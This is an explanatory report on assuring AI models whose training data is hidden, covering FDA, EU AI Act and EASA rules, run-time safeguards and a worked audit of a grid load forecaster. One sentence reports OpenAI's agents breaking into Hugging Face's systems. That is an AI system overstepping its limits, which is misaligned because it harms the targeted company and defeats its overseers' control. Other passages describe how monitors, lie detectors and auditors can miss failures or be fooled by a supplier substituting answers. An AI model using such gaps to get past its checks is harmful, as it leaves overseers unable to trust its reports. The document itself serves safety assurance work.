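The FDA already requires makers of many medical devices to show that the finished device is safe and effective before they sell it. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency says the paper proposes no policy change and sets no expectations for future applications. The paper also leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. It is at an earlier stage than EASA's proposal, which contains draft specifications.

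The FDA describes an evaluation approach that draws on how doctors are trained. The maker would first test the device on benchmarks outside the clinic, then confirm its performance in clinical use. Both steps evaluate the device, so the maker could do both without seeing the foundation model's training data. But if that data included the benchmark cases, the first step would overstate the device's ability.

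According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for robust monitoring afterwards. The case for this is strongest for rare faults. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice to one patient in 3,000. A study of 300 patients has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. If 30,000 patients use the device in its first year, about ten will receive the dangerous advice, so monitoring has a much better chance of finding the fault. But monitoring can find it only after patients have received the advice, and only if someone recognises the advice as wrong and reports it.

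It isn't clear whether the paper covers forecasting models. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the paper's definition of generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content. A TSFM that continues a patient's heart-rate record arguably does this. But the definition's examples are images, video, audio, text and other digital content, and a set of quantiles for the next hour is closer to the output of an ordinary predictive model. A hospital supplier that uses a TSFM should ask the FDA which approach applies.

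### Master files for foundation models

A company that builds a medical device on someone else's model often can't get the information a reviewer would want. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the underlying model can affect which requests the device refuses, how it formats its output and which version is running, but the device maker may have little access to proprietary details.

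The FDA's possible solution is a Foundation Model Device Master File. It would use an existing programme that lets suppliers give the agency confidential information. For a device that warns doctors about sepsis, it might work like this:

1. The model's developer sends a file directly to the FDA.
2. The device maker gets the developer's permission to refer to the file and cites it in its own application.
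3. FDA reviewers read the file alongside the maker's tests of the sepsis device.
4. The FDA decides whether to authorise that device for that use.

Taking part would be voluntary, and the file would not authorise anything by itself. The device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). For example, a good file on the language model in a sepsis device could not make up for the device missing half of all cases.

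HLTH (2026) lists training methods, known limitations, safety measures and healthcare evaluations as possible contents of a file. A safety auditor would also need the file to include the provenance of the training data, the known failures of each version and a commitment to give notice of updates. The auditor could then ask, for instance, whether the training data contained the public patient records that the maker used to test the model.

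This arrangement deals with the trade-secret objection well, because competitors never see the file. It is less useful to the device maker, which doesn't see the file either. If the file lists a weakness in readings from premature babies, the FDA can ask for more tests, but the maker can't design around a problem it hasn't been told about. To prevent this, the developer would have to share at least the known failures with its customers.

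A more serious objection is that developers may have little reason to take part. A file could attract device makers and save the developer from answering the same questions for each of them. But it takes work to maintain, and a written list of failures could hurt the developer in a lawsuit. Medical devices may also be a small part of a large developer's sales. Many large developers disclose very little about their data publicly, though some might tell the FDA more if it were kept confidential. Developers with good records would be the most likely to file, so the programme could be least useful for the models reviewers know little about.

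The FDA could give developers a stronger reason to provide a file on their models by asking for more testing of devices whose underlying model has none. Device makers would then prefer models with a file. This would raise costs for makers that use open-weight models from small teams, even when the models are good.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its main duties on the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A grid operator that builds a load forecaster around a downloaded model could be a provider, even though it did not train the model.

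The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but it isn't obvious that a forecaster used to set reserves is one. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as fire alarm controls. Setting reserves is part of the normal running of a grid, so the operator has a reasonable argument that its forecaster is not high-risk. A regulator could answer that setting the wrong reserve can lead to customers being disconnected.

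Many medical devices count as high-risk under a separate part of the EU AI Act that covers regulated products. For aviation, the Act applies mostly through EASA's rules, which have to take the Act's requirements into account.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems. The provider has to document where the data came from, how it was prepared and what gaps it has. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also reflect the geographical setting where people will use the system, so a Finnish operator could not rely only on data from Spain.

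Lawyers and auditors can read Article 10 in at least two ways when the provider uses a pretrained model. Standard Intelligence's *GPAI integration*, a compliance vendor's guide, argues that the provider can't satisfy Article 10 for pretraining data because it can't inspect or reproduce that data. On this reading, the most the provider can do is record the developer's disclosures and show that it made reasonable efforts to get more.

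A grid operator that trains nothing could instead argue that its duties cover only test data, because Article 10 applies the requirements to data sets "whenever such data sets are used" and test data is all it uses. That reading seems hard to reconcile with the article's purpose, since it would let any company avoid the rules on training data by buying its model from someone else. The Act does limit the duties to test data for systems that don't involve training a model, but a TSFM is a trained model even if the operator didn't train it.

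The recitals allow a provider to use third parties that offer certified checks of data governance and data integrity. Such a third party could inspect the corpus in confidence if the developer cooperates.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most provisions applying two years later, according to the introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. In the original text, the high-risk duties applied from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The original dates may no longer apply, so a provider should confirm its deadline in the current consolidated text before planning an audit around it.

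### What suppliers must tell the companies that build on their models

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to supply technical documentation to companies that build on those models. This documentation is separate from the public training-data summary and must include the type and provenance of the training data and how the developers selected it. Separately, Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs.

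Both duties have exceptions for free and open-source releases, and the exceptions differ.

| Model in a high-risk system | Documentation for general-purpose models | Written agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, commercial licence | Required | Required |
| General-purpose, free and open-source licence | Not required, unless the model poses systemic risk | Required |
| Forecasting only, commercial licence | Probably not required | Required |
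| Forecasting only, free and open-source licence | Probably not required | Not required |

"Systemic risk" is the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The table includes "probably" because a TSFM seems too specialised to count as general-purpose.

The last row describes the grid operator's likely choice, which is to download an open-source TSFM at no cost and run it on its own machines. The operator can then check exactly which weights it has, but the developer probably has no duty under the Act to tell it anything about the corpus. An operator that pays for a commercial licence has a stronger claim to information, although it may have less direct access to the model. Not every open-weight licence counts as free and open-source, so the operator should check the terms before assuming the exception applies.

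Even full documentation might not show whether last winter's load is a fair test. A description such as "Public energy data from Europe" gives the data's type and rough origin, but the operator needs to know which series the developer used and for which dates. The operator could ask for those details in a written agreement, or for the right to have an assessor search the corpus.

### When the model changes

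Approval applies to the version that the regulator or assessor examined. If a supplier releases a retrained model in July and stops serving the old one in September, the applicant has to find out what changed and how much of its evidence still applies.

EASA asks applicants to put the model, its data sets and the tools that transform the data under configuration management, which means recording each version and controlling every change. Issue 02 sets out which objectives an applicant should revisit after each kind of change. Moving an approved model to a new processor mainly requires repeating the implementation tests. Using it at a different airport means revisiting the data objectives and most of the training and testing objectives, because the operating domain has changed. Updating the software framework used to develop the model also means revisiting most of the training and testing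 objectives, even if the applicant collects no new data.

Under NPA 2025-07, a model could not learn while in service. Halldale quotes EASA as expecting developers to train updates offline and introduce them through a controlled and documented process. Developers would find it very hard to follow such a process with a hosted model that its supplier replaces without notice.

The FDA already allows for planned updates through the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes in advance certain future changes and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper sets out options ranging from internal documentation to FDA authorisation before a change, and that the FDA is asking how makers should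 detect changes to third-party models. A plan is much harder to write for a supplier's next model, whose data and design nobody outside the supplier knows, than for changes the maker controls, such as retraining on data from a new hospital.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Replacing the forecasting model could count as one, especially if the new version has narrower intervals in winter, but fixing a display error would not.

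All these rules assume that the applicant knows about any change to the model. An applicant that runs its own saved copy of the weights decides when the model changes. One that rents a model should have the supplier agree by contract to give notice of changes and keep the approved version available. It should still resend saved inputs to check that the supplier is doing so.

### Can an applicant comply without seeing the corpus?

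| | Aviation | US medical devices | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding requirements | Aviation law, plus special conditions in individual projects | Evidence that the finished device is safe and effective | High-risk duties once they apply, and duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| Not binding | Concept papers and NPA 2025-07 | August 2026 discussion paper, including master files | Commission proposals until adopted |
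| Compliance without seeing the corpus | Possible under Issue 02 if the supplier's documentation and the independence of the test data are good enough | Possible if tests of the device are convincing | Disputed for training data |

The FDA's approach is the most favourable to such an applicant, because the agency judges the device and a master file would only support that judgement. EASA's guidance also leaves a route open, but it is probably realistic only for low-criticality functions. The outcome under the AI Act is the least certain, since a strict reading of Article 10 could exclude a model that passes every test.

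That strictness can lead to a less safe choice. A grid operator might reject a well-tested TSFM and use a small model trained on five years of its own load, which it can document completely. If those years contained no severe winter, the small model could be more dangerous. But a regulator that ignored the training corpus would have no way to learn that a developer had deleted winter peaks as outliers, unless a test happened to include similar conditions.

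Under each set of rules, an applicant without access to the training data can strengthen its case with test data recorded after the model's release. The aircraft maker could freeze the weights and record several thousand new flights. This would satisfy EASA's rule against shared data points and support a test-based generalisation guarantee for the conditions those flights covered. The new flights would not supply the missing records of how the developer trained the model, so the aircraft maker should ask for those records before paying for the flights.

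## Whether tests and safeguards can replace knowledge of the training data

An operator that can't see a model's training data has to decide whether other evidence or safeguards can make up for this. Some people think nothing can replace knowing where the data came from. Others think good evidence from the finished system is enough. Still others think nobody needs to trust the model if a simpler system limits what it can do. An auditor can check the premises behind each view.

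### The case that provenance is indispensable

1. A test covers only the conditions that the tester tries or that happen to occur.
2. Some serious faults appear only in other conditions.
3. A model's behaviour in those conditions depends on what it learned in training.
4. An auditor who knows the training data can therefore tell where the model will fail, and nobody else can.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. Sun and colleagues' experiment with FourCastNet fits them well, because a list of the deleted storms would have revealed the danger at once.

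The fourth premise is the weakest, because a model's training data is a poor guide to its behaviour. GraphCast badly underpredicted several very wet storms even though it had trained on one. An auditor without records of the training data can still find many faults, including FourCastNet's, by testing the right conditions. Knowing the data helps most in choosing which tests to run. This knowledge is hardest to replace where nobody can run a test or would think to run one.

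### The case that evidence from the finished system is enough

1. People come to harm through a model's outputs, whatever data produced them.
2. An auditor can test the model on data recorded after its release, which it can't have trained on.
3. The test conditions represent the conditions of use.
4. The model in service is the one that the auditor tested.

On the view that tests can replace knowledge of the training data, a model that passes is safe enough to use, and one that fails is not, however complete the records of its training data are. The FDA takes a similar approach to medical devices.

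The third premise is the most likely to be false. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. Mallen was discussing AI systems in general, but the grid operator has the same problem with severe cold, because a year of testing includes so few cold spells. Artificial histories of colder weather help only a little, because nobody knows what the true load would have been. The operator can check only that the forecast responds sensibly.

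### The case for an opaque model inside a safe system

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, calls this approach containment-based trust. One interviewee, whose AI systems process the personal data of millions of citizens, treats the model as untrusted and relies on the architecture around it. The argument has four premises:

1. The model can affect the grid only through a channel that the safeguards control.
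2. The safeguards either recognise a dangerous output in time or limit the harm it can do.
3. The fallback is safe in the conditions that trigger it.
4. The safeguards are simple enough to verify.

If all four hold, it doesn't matter whether a bad forecast comes from a data error, a backdoor or an unusual winter.

The second premise is much harder to satisfy for a forecast than for a vehicle. A car can measure its distance from the car in front, but no instrument can show at 10 a.m. that the forecast for 6 p.m. is too low. If a simple system could reliably detect that error, the operator would use that system to forecast. The best response is to limit the harm without trying to detect the error. For example, the operator can forbid the model to commit much less capacity than the existing method would. The operator is then roughly as safe as before, provided the existing method was good enough.

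### How run-time safeguards work

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues describe the most developed recent version of this idea, which they call an assurance stack. Engineers design the system so that the foundation model assists but does not directly control it, test the whole system against explicit safety requirements, and formally verify the parts that are simple enough. The stack also has a run-time layer that follows an older design called Simplex, in which a monitor checks a capable but unverified controller and can switch control to a simpler, verified one.

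The same layout could work for the grid operator's 6 p.m. forecast. The figures are illustrative.

1. An input monitor checks the load history and the weather forecast for missing or frozen readings, wrong units and values outside the operating domain. If a check fails, the fallback makes the forecast.
2. The model forecasts, and an output check rejects impossible results, such as a 0.95 quantile below the median.
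3. The fallback forecasts the same hour. Its 0.95 quantile is 32,200 MW, while the model's is 31,500 MW. A rule lets the model go at most 300 MW below the fallback, so the software commits 31,900 MW of capacity.
4. Control-room staff review every forecast that a safeguard changed, with the reason on screen. One person can add capacity, but removing it takes two.

If load then reaches 32,400 MW, the shortfall is 500 MW instead of 900 MW. Zheng and colleagues call an adjustment like the one in step 3 "shielding" and a complete handover to the fallback "switching".

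Calling a fallback forecaster "verified" guarantees less than calling a car's emergency brake verified. Engineers can prove that the brake stops the car within a certain distance under stated assumptions. For the forecaster, they can prove only that the software calculates what its designers intended, and then check its record over past winters. A suitable fallback might be the operator's existing method, or a table of the highest load recorded at each temperature, plus a margin.

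The safeguards should be simple. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that the guards in such a design need more assurance than the AI component they check, and that using machine learning in a guard could make its behaviour impossible to verify. An interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* adds that if one AI component checks another, different people should develop and train each. A second time-series foundation model (TSFM) trained on the same public collections would be a poor guard because it might have the same gaps.

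Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda, with examples mostly from vehicles and drones. They caution that testing can suggest the threshold at which a monitor should step in, but that this threshold is not a formal guarantee. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, expects that regulators may ask for run-time monitors around language models because nobody can fully verify the models' internals. However, Ferrando notes that certification rules would first have to recognise evidence gathered during operation.

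### A safeguard with a complete guarantee

A safety net combines a neural network with a table of all its known errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, an August 2026 study from the German Aerospace Center, tested the idea on simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The original system looks up the right advice in a table that needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer has about 512 MB. The researchers therefore:

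1. trained small networks to reproduce the table
2. ran them on every entry, not just a sample
3. stored each entry that a network got wrong in a smaller table
4. had the system consult the smaller table first and use the network only if it found no match.

The result is correct for every entry by construction. The networks for horizontal manoeuvres reproduced 99.65% of entries, and the whole system took up 4.76 MiB. The networks for vertical manoeuvres reproduced 97.77%, and the system took up 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for the table of errors. A less accurate network would make the system larger but not less safe. EASA's required limit on errors in service is also easy to meet, because the error rate over the listed inputs is zero.

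The guarantee covers only those inputs. A real encounter usually falls between two entries, and the system uses the nearest one. The full aviation specifications would also involve up to about 10,000 times as many states.

A forecaster can't have this guarantee, because nobody has a table of correct answers about the future. Even the inputs are too numerous to list, since a history of just 24 hourly readings, each sorted into one of ten bands, has $10^{24}$ possible versions. The operator can still copy part of the design by listing conditions in which the model failed during testing, such as severe cold on a public holiday, and always using the fallback for them.

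### Where safeguards fail

An input monitor can miss conditions that are unfamiliar to the model. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that an input can lie inside the operating domain but outside what the model learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside the domain but may have appeared in too few training images for the detector to learn it.

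Similarly, an evening at −15°C would pass the operator's range check, which accepts temperatures down to −20°C, even if the corpus contained no winter that cold. To find this gap directly, the operator would have to compare the evening with the training data. It can use its own records instead, but they don't show what the model was trained on. The case for containment therefore depends partly on provenance, unless the safeguards limit harm without recognising unfamiliar inputs.

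A monitor trained on examples may recognise only the types of failure in those examples. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to spot language models' lies from the models' internal activations. With the most data and access, the detectors had an average AUC of 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and 0.67 on new types. More training data often made them slightly worse on new types.

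Even a fairly good monitor gives staff false alarms to check. Suppose that 5 of 90 winter days are unfamiliar to the model, and that a monitor flags 80% of those days and 5% of the other 85. It catches four unfamiliar days, misses one and raises about four false alarms. About half of its alarms are false, so staff may start to dismiss them.

The other main failure is a plausible forecast that is wrong. A forecast of 31,500 MW on a winter evening looks normal and passes every check, including human review, even if load turns out to be 34,000 MW. A fallback forecaster may not help if it relies on the same information. Suppose the model and the fallback each forecast dangerously low on 2% of days. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one day in 2,500. If half of the model's failures came from wrong temperature forecasts that also caused the fallback to fail, both would fail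 on at least one day in 100.

A safeguard can also act too late. The operator may see by 4 p.m. that load is running above the forecast, but a large offline power station can take many hours to start. Switching to the fallback then would improve the forecast without providing the missing capacity.

### Graded assurance and access for auditors

Outside auditors can fill some of the gaps in a developer's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The paper was written for companies with the most capable general-purpose models, so the audits it proposes would probably cost a small TSFM developer far too much.

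| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Interface to several model versions, some internal documents | Intentional concealment, undisclosed training | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | Undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
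| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights, training data, detailed logs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and hardware inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready within months, but thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. The difference between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters most to the grid operator. An AAL-2 auditor could read samples of the training data, but would have to assume that the samples were representative and that the developer was not hiding a training run.

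Deeper access to a model helps with some audit questions more than others. Goyal and colleagues also tested how well an auditor can measure a model's average bias between two groups of people, and found that extra queries and computing power helped much more than access to the model's internals. Deeper access was more useful for detecting a dishonest developer. When the developer answered a query with the model's response to another input, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance. Detection improved when the auditor could see the raw score, and improved further with access to the internal layers. The tests used small classifiers with five inputs, and a forecasting service reveals more than a yes or no, but the results suggest that an operator can measure coverage through an interface much more easily than it can catch a supplier that substitutes answers.

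Recent practice falls well short of the higher levels. Goyal and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. NPR reports that in September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the auditors' funding, access and reporting lines remain unsettled.

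### Who pays the auditor

Philanthropy and AI companies pay for most current assessments. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who depend on a company for future work or access may soften their findings, even if their fees don't depend on the result. They list insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies and business customers as other possible sources of funding, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and those companies. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) identifies another conflict of interest when a firm both audits and advises the same company.

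Some critics think the present auditors are too close to the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that has called for meaningfully independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman points to overlapping boards, former AI company staff and shared funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. These ties make it harder for an outsider to rule out bias, though they don't show that any finding was wrong. Several people behind *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and would benefit if companies adopted its proposals.

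Control over publication matters as much as money. The Financial Express column *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* proposes that evaluators control their technical conclusions. Under its proposal, companies could correct errors and ask an independent reviewer to withhold dangerous details. Utilities could write similar terms into a joint contract. If 20 of them split the cost of a $1 million audit, each would pay $50,000, and the auditor would be accountable to the model's users instead of its developer.

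### The grid operator's audit

The operator can do its own audit in ten steps. Passing one step does not make up for failing another, so any result in the third column stops approval until the operator resolves it.

| Step | Evidence | Result that stops approval | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the harm | Size and cost of past shortages | One bad forecast could cut off customers, and no safeguard could prevent it | Which other failures will coincide with a bad forecast |
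| 2. Fix acceptance limits | Timestamped limits, set before testing | A limit that neither tests nor safeguards can support | Whether the limits will suit a changed grid |
| 3. Examine records | Papers, code, dataset lists, the developer's written answers | False or contradictory statements about the data | Unlisted data and planted records |
| 4. Test for leakage | Release date, data cutoffs, a leakage audit of older data | No test data that is independent of training | Overlaps that the audit missed |
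| 5. Verify the weights and pipeline | Hashes of weights, code and libraries, plus saved forecasts | A mismatch that nobody can explain | Backdoors in the audited file |
| 6. Run delayed and live tests | Forecasts of post-release data, then a winter of forecasts logged in advance | A missed limit, or no gain over the existing method | Performance in a harsher winter |
| 7. Stress the model | Past cold spells, missing and faulty readings, small adversarial errors | A failure that the safeguards can't contain | Conditions that nobody thought to try |
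| 8. Test the fallback | Deliberate faults, and the fallback's record in past winters | A missed switch, or a shortfall above the limit | Other errors that mislead both forecasters |
| 9. Decide | All the results, reviewed by someone outside the project | Any unresolved problem from steps 1 to 8 | The true rate of rare failures |
| 10. Set triggers for a new audit | Logs of changes, errors and interventions | Nobody has the authority to suspend the model | Changes too slow to set off a trigger |

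The following example uses illustrative figures to show how the steps affect each other. The operator has downloaded an open-weight TSFM but still sets the reserves with its existing method, which will become the fallback.

The operator defines harm as load above committed capacity. Imports and fast reserves can cover 1,000 MW, so this is the largest shortfall it will accept once the safeguards have acted. It also registers these limits:

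- The model's average error must be at least 5% lower than the existing method's.
- Load may exceed the 0.95 quantile in at most 6% of winter hours, and in at most 10% of hours during any severe cold spell.
- Repeated forecasts from the same history may differ by at most 1 MW.

The operator's staff also want failures on no more than one day in ten years. No test of practical length could prove that this limit will be met, so the operator relies on the safeguards to meet it.

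The developer names its public datasets but not its private ones, and doesn't reply to a question about outliers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. The operator does the same with unanswered questions, and assumes that the corpus contained its older load data and that the developer deleted winter peaks. It therefore can't use old winters as independent tests, and it makes severe cold the priority for stress testing.

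A leakage audit of the older data finds nothing suspicious. Because such audits miss most contaminated datasets, the operator keeps its assumption and relies on data from after the release. The weights match the developer's hash, but three saved forecasts differ by 40 MW between the test and production machines. Engineers trace this to a library that fills missing readings differently. After they install the correct version, all the forecasts agree to within 1 MW.

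The model does well on the months since its release, so the operator runs it alongside the existing method from December to February, using the weather forecasts available each morning. The model's average error is 8% lower than the existing method's, and load exceeds the 0.95 quantile in 5.6% of hours. Both results are within the limits. But the winter has only one severe cold spell, which is not enough to show how well the model forecasts load in such weather.

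The stress tests therefore include ten severe cold spells from the archive. The model stays within its limit in nine and exceeds it in one. With one failure in ten independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 39%. This bound may be too low if the model was trained on those winters. In the failed spell, the model alone would have left a shortfall of 1,600 MW, compared with 400 MW for the existing method, which serves as the fallback. The rule that the model can go at most 300 MW below the fallback would have reduced the model's shortfall to 700 MW, which is within the limit.

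Next, engineers introduce 60 faults, such as frozen meters, wrong units and lost connections, and the system switches to the fallback every time. Up to about 5% of similar faults could still fail to trigger the fallback, by the rule of $3/n$. The engineers then give both forecasters a temperature forecast that is 5°C too warm for a cold evening. Both predict too little load, and the shortfall reaches 1,300 MW, which stops the approval. The operator adds a rule that commits another 500 MW whenever two weather services disagree by more than 3°C. The shortfall is 800 MW when the test is repeated, so the audit can continue. This rule won't help if both services make the same mistake.

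The operator can now reject the model, use it only for advice, or give it limited or full control. It chooses limited control, which lets the model commit up to 300 MW less than the fallback on ordinary days, but no less than the fallback in severe cold.

On the evening in the earlier example, fully trusting the model would have saved 700 MW of capacity compared with the fallback, but the rule allows a saving of only 300 MW. The operator pays for the other 400 MW because it lacks the evidence to show that going without it would be safe. If an assessor searched the corpus and found many severe winters with their peaks intact, the operator would have a reason to relax the rule gradually, but only more cold evenings in service could confirm that the change was safe.

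Brundage and colleagues propose that every certification list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. The operator sets these triggers:

- new weights, or any change to the software that prepares the data
- a new data centre or other connection above 500 MW
- load above the 0.95 quantile in more than 8% of hours over 60 days
- any shortfall above 1,000 MW
- new information about the training data
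- the approach of each winter.

While a review is under way, the fallback sets the reserves. Zheng and colleagues argue that after a change, engineers should only have to repeat the assurance work it affects. The operator would then repeat step 5 and a sample of the later tests after a library update, but go back to step 3 for new weights.

### The decision for a hosted model

With a hosted model, steps 4 to 6 give weaker evidence. The operator can't run a leakage audit that needs fine-tuning, can only resend saved histories to look for changes, and has to rely on live tests of whichever version is running.

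The contract therefore matters more, and it should fix the model version and let an independent assessor inspect the records. The operator should also run the fallback on its own machines so that it works when the service is down. If the supplier refuses to fix the version, the operator should not let the model reduce capacity at all.

It could still let the model add capacity above the fallback's level, up to a set maximum. A bad forecast or an unannounced update could then waste money but could not leave the grid with less capacity than the existing method would have provided.
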